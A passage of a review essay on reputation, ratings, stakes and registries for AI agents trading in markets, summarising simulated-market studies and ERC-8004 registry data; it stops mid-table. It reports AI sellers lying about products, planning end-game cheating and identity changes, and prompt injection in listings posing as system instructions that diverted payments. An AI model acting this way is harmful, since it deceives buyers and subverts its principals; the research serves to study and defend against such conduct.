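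None of the three studies changed these features one at a time. A useful next test would be to give CoopEval's agents the option to decline a partner and, separately, a short statement of what the group considers good conduct. If the option to decline accounted for most of the gain in cooperation, a marketplace could rely on ordinary competition between sellers. If the statement did, the marketplace would have to write a clear standard and make sure every agent received it.

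### From pairs to a shared resource

A reputation system that works for pairs of agents may not work in a commons. In CoopEval, reputation scored much lower in the public goods game than in the prisoner's dilemma, perhaps because agents, like the people in Duca and Nax's experiment, could not single out a free rider.

None of these experiments with AI agents tested the arrangement that worked best with people, in which a public goods game alternated with private helping. Agents in the compute-budget experiment shared a resource but had no private dealings to lose, while those in the gossip study's main game had private dealings but no shared resource. A direct test would add private trades of computing time to the compute-budget experiment and show each agent how much of the shared budget a trading partner had wasted. It would need to run for many nights, because agents have no reason to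 protect their records if they expect to disappear after one.

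## Simulated markets with AI buyers and sellers

A bad record does not hurt a seller if buyers ignore it. People usually avoid sellers with bad records, as Bolton and colleagues found in the laboratory, but AI agents may not. Researchers have begun to test this in simulated markets where AI agents buy, sell or do both. Most of these studies look at sellers who cheat their own customers, a problem that reputation can prevent more easily than overuse of a commons. They are still relevant to the commons, because buyers that keep returning to a seller that cheated them are unlikely to boycott one that harmed strangers.

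### Services that buyers cannot judge

A credence good is a product or service where the seller knows what the buyer needs, but the buyer cannot tell, even afterwards, whether the seller provided it. A driver whose car runs well after an expensive repair does not know whether a cheaper one would have been enough.

In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) simulated a market with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 playing four sellers and four buyers. Each buyer was equally likely to have a big problem or a small one, and only the sellers knew which. A major treatment cost the seller 6 and fixed either problem, while a minor treatment cost 2 and fixed only a small one. Fixing the problem was worth 10 to the buyer. Sellers posted a price for each treatment, and a buyer who chose a seller had to accept whatever that seller recommended and charged. A buyer who stayed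 out of the market received 1.6.

Sellers could treat too little, treat too much, or charge for the major treatment after giving the minor one. Erlei and Meub compared three rules.

| Rule | What sellers must do | Prediction for selfish players | Total income per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | Minor treatment for everyone, at a price of 3 | 12 |
| Verifiability | Charge for the treatment they gave | Honest treatment, at prices of 3 and 7 | 24 |
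| Liability | Fix the problem | Every problem fixed, at a price of 5 | 24 |

Verifiability works in theory because a seller who charges 3 for one treatment and 7 for the other makes a profit of 1 on either, and so has no reason to choose the wrong one.

Sellers also received different instructions. Some had no stated objective, and others were told to maximise their own payoff, care only about fairness between themselves and the buyer, or maximise the two sides' joint payoff. Each combination of rule and instruction ran in 50 one-shot markets.

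With no rule, sellers without an objective charged an average of about 8 for the major treatment, and they planned to give every buyer the minor treatment at that price. Buyers avoided them and the selfish and fair sellers, and visited only sellers who were maximising the joint payoff. Those sellers treated buyers honestly but charged so little that they lost money. Liability brought every buyer into the market whatever the sellers' instructions. Many sellers still overcharged, but this only moved money from buyers to sellers.

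In the verifiability markets, sellers without an objective charged about 4 for the minor treatment and 7 for the major one, which earned them 2 and 1 respectively. They planned to give everyone the more profitable minor treatment. It fixes the problem half the time, so a buyer could expect to gain 1 by entering the market and 1.6 by staying out. Every buyer entered anyway. Erlei and Meub conclude that the buyers responded to the low prices and not to the incentives those prices gave sellers.

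### Buyers that return to cheats

Erlei and Meub then ran 15 markets for each combination, each lasting 16 rounds, without the liability rule. In some markets, sellers kept the same names, so buyers could remember how each had treated them, while in others the names changed every round. Buyers never saw how a seller had treated anyone else, so these markets tested the effect of personal experience, not public ratings.

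Prices fell over the first few rounds and most buyers entered. The table compares the markets without a rule with an earlier experiment in which people played the same game.

| Players | Big problems under-treated, changing names | Big problems under-treated, fixed names | Buyer's income per round, changing names | Buyer's income per round, fixed names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 73% | 64% | 1.21 | 0.94 |
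| AI, no objective | 100% | 87% | 1.61 | 2.87 |
| AI, selfish sellers | 100% | 100% | 2.50 | 0.87 |
| AI, fair sellers | 2% | 5% | 5.55 | 4.42 |
| AI, joint-payoff sellers | 6% | 3% | 6.23 | 6.42 |

Buyers can detect under-treatment because the problem remains, so with fixed names they could recognize and avoid a seller that had failed them. When sellers were selfish, however, buyers kept returning as long as prices were low, and they earned about half what they would have earned by staying out of the market. Fixed names made sellers without an objective somewhat less likely to under-treat, but overcharging rose from 62% to 100%. Among people, fixed names reduced it from 79% to 62%.

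The human buyers were not shrewd either, since they also earned less than 1.6 a round. Everyone also knew that the game would end after 16 rounds, and theory predicts that reputation should make no difference in a game with a known end. The results still suggest that a record that restrains human sellers may not restrain AI sellers whose customers are AI agents that shop on price.

Sellers' instructions mattered much more than whether their names were fixed or changing, but a principal has to be willing to tell its agent to be fair. With no rule, fair sellers earned about 0 a round under changing names and 0.93 under fixed names, while sellers without an objective earned more than 2. Under verifiability, which rules out overcharging, fair sellers earned 0.85 and 1.15 respectively, more than sellers with any other instruction. A rule against overcharging may therefore also promote honesty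 indirectly, by making an honest agent the most profitable one to deploy.

### Taking the first offer

Buyers can also fail to use reputation because they do not compare sellers at all. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market at Microsoft where customers' agents search a directory, message businesses' agents, receive offers and pay. The largest version had 100 fictional customers and 300 businesses, either Mexican restaurants or contractors. Each customer wanted certain items and features, such as tacos and outdoor seating, and a purchase that lacked any of them was worth nothing.

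Agents running GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose almost as well as possible when the marketplace showed them the three best matches. Longer lists led to worse choices. As the number of search results rose from 3 to 100, the value customers received fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4.

Most models contacted only a few of the businesses on a long list. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them, but this did not lead to better choices. If 100 customers' agents each wrote to 100 businesses, the businesses would have to handle 10,000 conversations to make about 100 sales. Their capacity to answer would then be a commons, and a customer's agent that wasted it would harm other customers without cheating anyone.

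All the models strongly favoured the first offer they received, accepting it 60% to 100% of the time, and they rarely chose the third. The most balanced case was GPT-4.1 hiring contractors, where it accepted the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13%. An agent that pays the first business to reply cannot use ratings to choose between businesses. Businesses in such a market would gain more by replying faster than by improving their service.

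The simulated market had no ratings, and agents did not learn from earlier purchases, so it could not show whether they would act on a seller's genuine record. But Bansal and colleagues did test false claims of reputation by adding invented awards or customer reviews to business descriptions. These claims had little effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Flash, but two smaller models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, sent more money to the businesses that made them. Other tests used prompt injection, in which a description contained text posing as system instructions to choose the business. Businesses that did this often received all the payments from the weaker models, including GPT-4o. A marketplace that wants AI buyers to rely on its ratings therefore has to keep them clearly separate from anything sellers write.

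### Used cars and false identities

In *Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026), newer models bought used cars in a market with working ratings. Twelve sellers, all running Gemini 3 Flash, offered cars to twelve buyers for 50 rounds. One fraudster controlled up to nine of the sellers and advertised poor cars as good ones. Buyers saw up to five listings at a time, each with a description, a price and the percentage of the seller's last ten votes that were positive. When one of the fraudster's identities fell below 30%, the fraudster replaced it with a new one that started at 80%.

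Honest sellers kept nearly perfect ratings, while the fraudster's identities fell to between 40% and 50%. The fraudster took less than 5% of sales revenue when it controlled three of the twelve sellers, and 10% to 17% when it controlled nine. Buyers running Gemini 3 Flash resisted the fraud better than those running Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT 5.4. The fraudster's low share of revenue with nine sellers means buyers avoided most of its listings, but the descriptions and prices could have put them off as well as the ratings. Karten and colleagues judge that the buyers did not use the gap in ratings systematically.

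Buyers did better when their instructions told them to weigh the seller's rating, the description, typical prices and their own past purchases. With six fraudulent sellers, these instructions cut the fraudster's share of revenue by about 30%. Since the instructions covered all four factors, the result does not show how much the ratings contributed. Still, a principal could probably benefit more from a rating system just by telling its agent to use it.

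The fraud also harmed honest buyers. As the number of fraudulent sellers rose from three to nine, purchases fell from about ten a round to six, because buyers turned down more of the listings they saw. Cheats damaged trust that honest sellers also depended on, as in the laboratory market with human traders.

In another simulation by Karten and colleagues, five firms sold the same product for a simulated year, and each customer bought from the cheapest firm they saw. With Gemini 3 Flash, firms undercut one another until 87% of them went bankrupt, and the survivors then charged more than three times the cost of supplying the product. Firms running Claude Sonnet 4.6 all survived under the same conditions. Customer ratings would not have revealed the collective harm from undercutting, because customers who bought below cost would have had every reason to give the seller five stars.

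### Ratings backed by a stake

*Market Design Interventions for Safer Agentic AI* (Mehta, Nichols and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on seller fraud with 250 people and about 5,000 rounds of product sales, in which AI agents sold to human buyers. When ratings were the only check on the sellers, they advertised deceptively. They did so less when they could back a claim with a "truth warrant", a stake that a seller forfeits if a buyer successfully challenges the claim.

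*Truth Warrants Increase Economic Value and Accelerate Product Sales in Digital Marketplaces* (2025), a working paper that appears to describe the same experiment, estimates that both ratings and warrants increased sales, so human buyers did act on reputation. The estimated effect of warrants was nearly twice that of ratings, although the comparison depends on how one scales a rating against a warrant, which is either present or absent. Warrants also brought forward a product's first sale by nearly half the length of the experiment, which suggests that they could help honest newcomers with no record.

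In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) replaced the human buyers with AI agents and used GPT-4o for both buyers and sellers. An honest sale of a high-quality product earned the seller 4, while passing off a low-quality product as high-quality earned the seller 6 and cost the buyer 4. A seller who backed a high-quality claim with a warrant put 8 at stake. If q is the chance that a buyer challenges a false claim, cheating under a warrant earns 6 − 8q on average, so honesty earns more when q is above one in four. Buyers have good reason to challenge, because a successful challenge costs them 1 and brings them the 8.

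| Average per run | Ratings only | Ratings and warrants |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases | 357 | 462 |
| Misrepresented products bought | 46 | 14 |
| Sellers' total profit | 1,234 | 1,625 |
| Buyers' total gain | 776 | 1,485 |

Lei and colleagues also asked the sellers about their plans. With ratings alone, all of them intended to cheat near the end, and 63% intended to return under a new identity. They behaved better than these answers suggest, as only 13% of the products bought were misrepresented. Every market displayed ratings, so the experiment cannot show whether AI buyers used them or whether sellers would have been just as honest without them.

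### Penalties without the truth

A warrant works only if someone can establish whether the claim was true. Marketplaces often cannot do this and have only a count of customer complaints. Yang, Fan and colleagues (2026) designed a penalty for this situation in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*. In their simulation, AI merchants wrote product listings and could invent features such as waterproofing. Telling them to be honest did not stop them. When they were under pressure to beat competitors, 43% to 93% of the features they added were false, depending on the model and the wording of the instruction.

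Each merchant has a reputation r between 0 and 1, which recovers by a fixed share ρ of the distance to 1 each round. The simplest penalty would lower r in proportion to the complaint rate D. But some satisfied customers complain by mistake, so an honest merchant's reputation would settle below 1. If mistaken complaints run at 5%, the penalty equals D and ρ is 0.2, it settles at 0.75, or 3.75 stars out of five. Yang and colleagues instead subtract

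c(1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ).

The marketplace does not penalize merchants for complaints up to the threshold τ, because even honest merchants receive some. It sets τ by adding a margin to the complaint rate of the merchants with the fewest complaints, whom it assumes to be honest. The experiment used a τ of about 7.5%.

The factor 1 + λr makes the penalty heavier for merchants with good reputations. Customers scrutinise a trusted merchant's claims less and are less likely to complain when misled, so each complaint has to count for more. If misled customers complain with probability p₀ about a merchant with no reputation and p₁ about one with a perfect reputation, λ is p₀/p₁ − 1. The experiment's value of 3.6 means that misled customers are 4.6 times as likely to complain about the merchant with no reputation. The marketplace never learns who was misled, so it cannot measure this ratio and has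 to assume a value. The constant c sets the overall severity of the penalty.

For example, a merchant with a 5% complaint rate loses nothing. If the rate is 17.5%, a merchant with a perfect reputation loses 0.46c, while one with a reputation of 0.2 loses 0.17c.

Yang and colleagues tested the new penalty on data from real product catalogues, with 30 competing merchants and four models from 2024 and 2025. Honest merchants kept all their sales under the new penalty, 91% under a strong penalty proportional to complaints, and 96% under three established methods. The new penalty also had the best combined result for consumers and honest merchants with every model.

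However, the simulation assumed that customers buy less from merchants with low ratings. In a separate test, four AI models chose between an honest listing and the same listing with invented features. They preferred the false one at least 80% of the time, and usually more than 90%, but they saw no ratings. The study shows what the penalty achieves if buyers respond to reputation, but it didn't test whether AI buyers do. A marketplace could move low-rated merchants down its search results, so that ratings affect sales even if no buyer reads them.

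### Where the penalty fails

The penalty alone barely changed what the merchants wrote. They became more honest only when they got a note after their reputation fell, saying that "whatever you CHANGED in your last listing is hurting you" and that they should reverse it. A version of the note that kept reminding them reduced false claims by 57 and 62 percentage points with the two models that lied most, and by 17 and 34 points with the others. A neutral note at the same moments had no effect.

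Yang and colleagues interpret this as self-interest, because the note never mentioned honesty and the merchants received it only after losing reputation. But the note also included an instruction to undo their last change, so they may have just been following it. A version of the note that appeared every round made merchants more honest even when lying did not hurt their reputation, so the wording can have an effect without any penalty. In a real market, the merchant's principal would decide whether its agent received such notes.

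A merchant could also tell just enough lies to stay below the threshold. When Yang and colleagues told AI merchants to try this, the merchants lied too often and lost their reputations. A perfectly calculating merchant would do better, but it would mislead only about 2% of customers under the experiment's assumptions. That rises to about 9% if only 30% of misled customers complain, and to 12.5% if the rate of mistaken complaints quadruples to 20%.

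The method fails when misled customers complain only slightly more often than satisfied ones. A merchant with a 50% margin can lie without limit once the complaint rate among misled customers falls to 1.5 times the rate of mistaken complaints among satisfied ones. On eBay, perhaps one in twenty disappointed buyers left a record of their disappointment. At that rate, the penalty could restrain liars only if fewer than about 3.3% of satisfied customers complained by mistake.

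The threshold is harder to set if most merchants lie, as they did in this simulation when there was no penalty. Even the merchants with the fewest complaints may be liars, in which case the marketplace would tolerate too much lying. The experiment also did not let merchants escape a bad record by returning under a new name.

### From simulated markets to real ones

Simulations are good at exposing weaknesses and comparing rules under identical conditions. If an honest merchant loses sales under one penalty and not under another, the difference comes from the penalty. The rates of cheating they produce are much less reliable. When Lei and colleagues let sellers exchange messages and added news of financial trouble, the number of misrepresented products under ratings alone fell from 46 to between 7 and 10, although they had expected such pressure to encourage fraud. In Erlei and Meub's markets,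 one sentence about the sellers' objective determined whether fixed names helped or hurt buyers.

The agents in these simulations also had nothing to lose and no owner with anything to lose. A real owner might replace an agent that kept buying from cheats, or tell it to check ratings. Real fraudsters would adapt too, and they would have longer to do it than the 5 to 50 rounds that most of these markets lasted. Using one model for all the buyers also gives them the same weaknesses, so a single trick can work on every one of them.

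Anthropic's *Project Deal* came closer to a real market. Agents bought and sold employees' belongings in the company's Slack workspace without asking the employees to approve the deals. The project ran four versions in parallel, and in one of them the employees then exchanged the goods. According to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic ran a pilot called Project Deal where AI agents represented employees* (2026), 69 people each had a $100 budget, and their agents made 186 deals worth more than $4,000. The participants were colleagues, so they had other reasons to be honest.

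People with more advanced models got better deals, but those who did worse did not seem to notice. This makes it less likely that owners will correct the mistakes AI buyers make in simulations. An owner who does not notice a bad deal has no reason to replace the agent or leave the seller a bad rating.

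## Identity and reputation systems built for AI agents, and the case against them

In the simulated markets, the experimenters gave every agent an identity and decided who could see its ratings. AI agents from different companies have no shared operator to do this, so engineers have begun building public records that any agent can read. Some of these records are on blockchains such as Ethereum, public ledgers that many computers maintain together so that no single company controls them.

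### One job through the Ethereum standards

*ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposes a standard way to record AI agents' identities, their ratings and the results of independent checks on their work. It leaves payment to other systems, such as x402, which dates from May 2025. That system lets software pay for data, computing and other online services in stablecoins, which are digital currencies meant to hold a steady value (Gatta and colleagues). *ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026) adds a design for escrow. Both standards are drafts, but developers have already used them.

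Suppose a buyer's agent needs a market report that costs $9. *What is ERC-8004?* (Singh, 2026), a guide from the blockchain company Alchemy, describes how such a job could proceed.

1. The buyer's agent searches the Identity Registry for a seller. Each entry has a number, an owner's account and a link to a file that describes the agent and how to contact it.
2. It looks up the seller in the Reputation Registry. Each rating is a number with up to two labels, such as "uptime", and sometimes a link to a longer review.
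3. The two agents agree on terms, and the buyer's agent pays the seller's x402 invoice.
4. The seller's agent delivers the report.
5. The buyer's agent rates the seller and can attach its receipt to show that it was a customer.

In this sequence the buyer pays before it can judge the report. With ERC-8183, the buyer instead locks the $9 in a program on the blockchain and names an evaluator. After the seller submits the report, only the evaluator can release the money or refund it. If the evaluator has done neither by the deadline, anyone can trigger a refund to the buyer. Crapis and colleagues recommend passing the result to ERC-8004, so a completed job counts in the seller's favour.

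The rules allow the buyer to act as evaluator, and a buyer in that role can keep the report but still reject it and take back the $9. The seller also goes unpaid if an independent evaluator misses the deadline. In either case, the program gives the seller no way to appeal. CryptoSlate points out that the standard does not by itself settle disputes or make evaluators trustworthy. A participant in the *ERC-8183* discussion on the Ethereum Magicians forum proposed assigning evaluators at random and making them deposit a stake, so that buyers could not choose their own evaluator.

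ERC-8004's third part, the Validation Registry, would let a seller ask a named validator to check a piece of work. The validator might repeat the job, and lose a stake if it reported dishonestly, or it might verify a technical proof of which software produced the result. Singh reports that the developers withdrew this registry for revision, and it was not part of the official deployment in September 2026.

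| Component | What it records | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Identity Registry | The agent's number, owner's account and description | Who the owner is and whether the software has changed |
| Reputation Registry | Ratings from any account except the agent's owner and operators | Whether the rater was a customer, and what the number measures |
| Validation Registry | A validator's score from 0 to 100 | Whether the validator is competent and honest |
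| x402 | A payment | Whether the buyer got what it paid for |
| ERC-8183 | The money in escrow and the evaluator's decision | Whether the decision was fair |

An owner can also sell an agent's identity, and its ratings go with it. Hadfield and Koh ask whether a market for reputations is desirable. In such a market, an owner who plans to leave would have a reason to protect the agent's record until the sale. But after the sale, customers would rely on ratings that the new owner did not earn.

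### What the registries contain

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected every identity and rating on three blockchains from the launch of ERC-8004 in early 2026 to 13 May.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
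| Accounts that gave ratings | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Ratings without proof of payment or a link to a task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Ratings from suspected false identities | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents that would have no ratings left without these | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Only about 12,000 of the 173,473 registered agents, or 7%, had a valid file listing a service, and a listing does not prove that the service works. Many of the others were empty entries. Counts of owners can mislead too, because some platforms register agents for their users. One account on Base, associated with a platform called Nookplot, received 6,975 identities and transferred 6,909 of them.

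Most ratings did not come with evidence of a purchase, and there may not have been one. On Base, only 6.2% of the accounts that gave ratings had sent a payment of the kind x402 uses during the study. The other accounts gave 94.9% of the ratings. Some of their owners may have paid from a different account, but that is unlikely to explain so many ratings.

Xiong and colleagues suspected accounts of belonging to the same party if their first funds came from the same source. This is not proof, since a company that supplied its customers with funds could produce the same pattern. But the largest groups also worked through long lists of agents, reusing the same scores and labels, which looks automated. Among agents that also had other ratings, the suspect ratings typically raised scores by 11 points on Ethereum and lowered them by 9 on BNB Smart Chain.

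Even honest ratings would be hard to interpret, because the standard does not fix a scale. Some accounts on Ethereum seem to have rated agents out of 5 under the label "review", while others used the same label for ratings out of 100. Hundreds of entries on Base were revenue figures rather than ratings. The registry's built-in summary takes a plain average of the entries a reader selects, so one extreme entry can outweigh many honest ones. Posting an entry cost less than a cent on BNB Smart Chain and Base. Xiong and colleagues recommend a fixed scale for each label, a median instead of the average, and a limit on how much any one reviewer can affect a score.

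These figures come from a very young market with little money in it. The median agent on Base, among those whose x402 payments the researchers could trace, had received 70 cents in total. *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, a study on an Ethereum research forum, found that registered agents rarely rated one another. Escrow is newer still, and a participant in the *ERC-8183* discussion welcomed another developer's system as the first they knew of in commercial use. More valuable trade would give owners more reason to protect their agents' records, but it would also make false ratings more profitable.

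Some companies already calculate their own scores from the public data. Helixa, for example, ignores the registry's average and scores agents on Base from 0 to 100. Its scores help only the buyers who use Helixa, and any such service has to separate reliable ratings from unreliable ones. *AgentValve* (2026), which proposes a way to control agents' payments, adds that a reputation score does not limit how much a buyer can lose. An agent that treats a high score as permission to pay may therefore need a separate spending limit.

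### The argument that AI agents cannot hold a reputation

Better rules could remove many false ratings, but Hu and colleagues argue that reputation would still fail because AI agents lack the properties that make it work for people. They describe reputation as a loop in which others judge an agent's conduct, those judgements affect how much work it gets, and the prospect of losing work affects its later conduct. They identify eight preconditions for this loop and four features of AI agents that prevent them from being met.

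| Precondition | What it requires | Features said to break it |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent identity | Old ratings describe the agent that customers meet today | Swappable parts, easy copying |
| Continuity | Past conduct helps to predict future conduct | Swappable parts, changeable persona |
| Repeated dealings | The same agent returns to the market | Swappable parts, changeable persona |
| Memory | The agent and the community both remember what happened | Detachable memory, easy copying |
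| Observability | Others can find out how the agent really behaves | Swappable parts, changeable persona |
| Sensitivity to sanctions | The agent minds losing its reputation | Detachable memory, easy copying |
| Costly identity | Starting again under a new name is expensive | Swappable parts, easy copying |
| Social learning | Others change their conduct when they see offenders punished | Detachable memory, easy copying |

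An agent's operator can replace its AI model, instructions, tools or stored memories without changing its name. Its ratings may then describe a system that no longer exists. A developer raised a similar concern in the forum discussion of *ERC-8004*, pointing out that the agent's signature does not cover the model it uses.

An agent's persona, the character it presents, can change even if its model does not. Hu and colleagues cite research in which assigning a model a different persona made its output up to six times as toxic. Personas can also drift during ordinary conversations, and some models have behaved well in tests but differently elsewhere. Good behavior on many small jobs may therefore be weak evidence of how an agent will behave on a large one.

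Hu and colleagues think punishment cannot reform an agent, mainly because its memory is detachable. The model at its core does not change as it works, and the operator can erase whatever it has stored outside the model. They imagine telling an agent that it has been in jail for past misconduct. The agent may express remorse and promise to do better, but the lesson is lost as soon as the text about jail is gone. Agents are also easy to copy, so an operator can replace a punished agent with an identical one in seconds.

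Hu and colleagues compare this with dissociative identity disorder, in which a person has two or more distinct personality states and memory gaps between them. Courts have never agreed on whether to hold the person responsible or consider each personality separately. An AI agent lacks even the single body that a person with the disorder has. Hu and colleagues trace all eight preconditions to having a body that persists, suffers and is hard to copy. They also warn that a rating system could make customers overconfident and let operators blame a score for their own failures.

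### Who minds losing the reputation

Reputation can work as long as the principal stands to lose income, even if a bad reputation does not hurt the software itself. A firm whose agent is losing customers can rewrite the agent's instructions or replace its model, whether or not the agent remembers anything.

Hu and colleagues accept that this works for today's services, which have identifiable operators. But they expect it to work less well as agents hire other agents, because the person at the start of the chain may be blamed for decisions they neither understood nor controlled. Some agents may have no principal, such as those that keep running after their owners abandon them. Hu and colleagues cite blockchain agents that already control their own money. These exceptions are real, but Hu and colleagues do not estimate how common they are, and a market could refuse to admit agents without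 an accountable owner.

They have a similar answer for corporations, which have reputations but no bodies. Shareholders can lose money and executives can go to prison, so people still bear the consequences. An owner who depends on an AI agent's income bears them too. The corporate example therefore supports a reputation system whose penalties reach owners, though it gives no reason to expect software to feel shame.

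Some agents also respond to reputation directly. In the gossip experiments by Zhu and colleagues, reasoning models that had never helped anyone began to help most of the time once others could criticise them in public. They did not need to be punished first, because they could work out from their instructions and the messages how a bad reputation would harm them. Hu and colleagues object to similar evidence from RepuNet because its agents kept fixed identities and software and faced no attackers. This is a good reason to doubt that the results would carry over to an open market, but in making the objection they concede that a model can respond to reputation without any change to its parameters.

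For customers who use ratings only to choose between agents, what matters is whether a rating still describes the agent.

### What a record should follow

Hu and colleagues make a stronger case about continuity. If an operator changes an agent's model, its earlier ratings may be a poor guide to its current service. One solution, which they favour, is configuration binding. It uses cryptography to tie a record to a particular combination of model, instructions, tools and memory. Any change triggers a new evaluation and resets the agent's reputation.

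This makes ratings more accurate but keeps histories short. An agent that completes 50 jobs a day and updates its software every week would never have more than 350 jobs on its record. If every new memory counted as a change, the agent would have almost no record. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has settled how large a change must be to count.

Resetting the whole record would also make whitewashing easier, since an operator could escape a bad reputation by editing a few words of the agent's instructions. A market could avoid this by letting evidence of competence expire when the software changes but keeping penalties for misconduct attached to the owner. Customers would then know how well the current version works and whether its owner has misused earlier ones.

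Records about developers could also help. Hu and colleagues report that most of the agents in a 2025 index relied on three families of models, so a serious fault in one model matters to the customers of many agents. But a developer's record cannot replace the owner's, because the same model may check prices once an hour for one owner and every second for another.

Hu and colleagues overstate what theory proves about identities that are free to create. They write that cooperation collapses when new identities are free, but Friedman and Resnick found that it can survive if newcomers accept worse treatment at first. They also say that no reputation system for agents can resist false identities, but Cheng and Friedman proved this only for systems that give no account special weight. The theory and the ERC-8004 data do support the narrower conclusion that a market open to everyone cannot rely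 on unfiltered ratings.

A stake could replace the fear of losing a reputation, even if the agent has no memory. Hu and colleagues agree that large deposits could make false identities unprofitable, but they argue that this is economic regulation rather than reputation, and that it does not address changes in an agent's parts, persona or memory. The first objection is partly about labels, because a market can use both. The second is correct, because a stake gives an owner a reason to test each update but does not show customers whether the update works.

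Observability is the hardest of the eight preconditions to meet in a commons, and that has little to do with AI. A human with a body, a memory and a lifelong reputation can also overuse a shared service if nobody can tell who slowed it down.

### Monitoring in place of reputation

Hu and colleagues propose replacing reputation with controls that operate before or during an agent's work. Besides configuration binding, they want monitors that continuously compare what an agent does with what its operator declared it would do. If the two differ, the system would automatically restrict or stop the agent.

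This could prevent damage instead of punishing it afterwards, like the check that made agents read their messages before ordering in the experiment by Paliskara and colleagues. But overuse often consists of permitted actions. Each of the ten agents on the booking service could declare that it may send an extra request and then send it. A monitor that checks each agent separately would detect no violation, so the service also needs a limit based on total traffic.

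Somebody would have to set that limit and hear complaints from agents that the system stopped by mistake. Hu and colleagues do not say who would do this, and they describe their proposal as a change of approach, not a finished design. A reputation system raises the same questions, but they are more urgent when a program can shut down a business in seconds.

### Registration and liability

To reach an agent's owner, others must know who the owner is. Hadfield and Koh note that in ancient Athens, men had to be registered in their father's village to be citizens, and only citizens could own land or use the courts to enforce contracts. A similar rule for AI agents would make registration a condition of doing business. One option they discuss is registering each contracting agent to a person or organisation that is legally responsible for everything the agent does.

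Existing law does not go that far. Hadfield and Koh explain that the law rarely holds people liable for harm they could not have foreseen or prevented. A principal is normally liable for a human agent's actions only if they fall within the agent's actual or apparent authority. It is hard to say what lies within the authority of an AI agent whose only instruction is to make a million dollars. New rules could make owners liable for more, but that might discourage them from using agents whose behaviour they cannot predict.

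Another option is to treat an AI agent as a legal person, like a corporation. People could then sue the agent, but winning would be pointless unless it had assets a court could seize. Hu and colleagues describe a related proposal by Arbel, Goldstein and Salib for "algorithmic corporations", which people would own and AI systems would run. Either arrangement would work much like a stake, with a court deciding when the agent must pay.

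Hadfield and Koh also consider licences for agents in fields such as law or finance. Governments might require these agents to pass tests, or to trade only on approved platforms that can monitor them. Such a platform could keep more reliable records than an open registry. Reliable records matter because, in a model by Pei that Hadfield and Koh describe, cooperation always breaks down among long-lived players who can manipulate their records, though it can sometimes survive among players with shorter careers.

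Registration under ERC-8004 is voluntary, and each entry points to an account that may not be traceable to a person. ERC-8004 therefore does not supply the registration system that Hadfield and Koh found missing in December 2025. The owners of AI agents are still subject to the general law of contracts, agency and product liability.

Liability is better suited to large losses than to small, scattered ones. In the ten-agent example, none of the agents harmed by an extra request would go to court over a loss of 1. The sender's principal could also argue that it could not have foreseen how busy the service would be. The service's operator would be a more practical claimant, since it has the log and could combine all the losses in one case. It could also limit requests in its terms of use, so that it would only have to prove that the agent exceeded the limit.

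### Auctions for shared resources

In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) suggest designing markets for AI agents deliberately instead of letting them emerge by accident. They call such a market a sandbox economy and consider how far to separate it from the human economy, for instance by giving agents their own currency. Separation could help contain an event like the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading contributed to a sudden collapse in share prices. But no single company or government can decide how separate the market will be, so separating it is itself a collective action problem.

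They expect a good reputation to be worth more to an agent than the gains from cheating, provided that suitable institutions support the reputation system. They also propose charging for the use of shared resources. Each user would receive the same amount of the agents' currency, which their agents would use to bid for computing power, data or priority in a queue. If two assistants wanted the same holiday accommodation, one could give way in return for credits and spend them later on something its user cared about more.

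An auction deals with overuse directly, because an agent that wants more has to pay for it. Giving users equal credits would also avoid excluding the poor, which entry fees can do. However, this advantage would shrink if users could buy more credits with ordinary money, which Tomašev and colleagues think may be possible. A person who registered under ten names would receive ten allowances, so even a market that prices its resources has to identify its members.

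Other inequalities would remain. Tomašev and colleagues warn that more capable agents may bid more skilfully, and that people without agents would have no say in how the market shared out resources. The auction also covers only what its operator puts up for sale, which could include places in a queue but not the trust that false ratings destroy.

### Separate records for separate tasks

A single score can hide what an agent is good at. *AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes keeping a separate record, or "card", for each type of work. Each entry would include how the result was checked and how strong that check was. An expert's attempt to find faults, for example, would count for more than an automated test. Agents would also deposit collateral, which they could lose for poor work.

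They illustrate the idea with two agents that compete to check the security of a financial program handling $10 million.

| | Agent α | Agent β |
|---|---|---|
| Debugging | 500 jobs, 92% successful, automated tests | 50 jobs, 88% successful |
| Security audits | 10 jobs, automated scans | 30 jobs, 85% successful, expert review |

A single score would probably favour α, which has done far more work. AgentReputation would ignore the debugging jobs and favour β, whose audits have passed a stronger check. It could still consider α if α deposited more collateral. Thirty jobs is a small sample, though, so β's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 95%. Chishti and colleagues have not tested the system and leave open how to measure the strength of a check and how newcomers should build a record.

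Chishti and colleagues' design handles evidence better than ERC-8004 because each entry must record who did what and how this is known. It also has a place to record later disputes, reversed decisions and penalties. Since agents and verifiers might collude, they suggest assigning verifiers at random, much like the proposal for ERC-8183's evaluators.

However, keeping separate records for each type of job could weaken protection for a commons. In Milinski's experiments, people contributed to a shared pot because those who withheld money received less help in a different game. If buyers of security audits look only at security cards, an agent that overloads a booking site will lose none of their business. A card for the use of shared services would therefore have to count in every type of job, even though a debugging card should not.

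### Reporting overuse and appealing

None of these systems was designed mainly to protect a commons, but each could record some kinds of overuse.

| System | Who could record overuse | What the accused could do |
|---|---|---|
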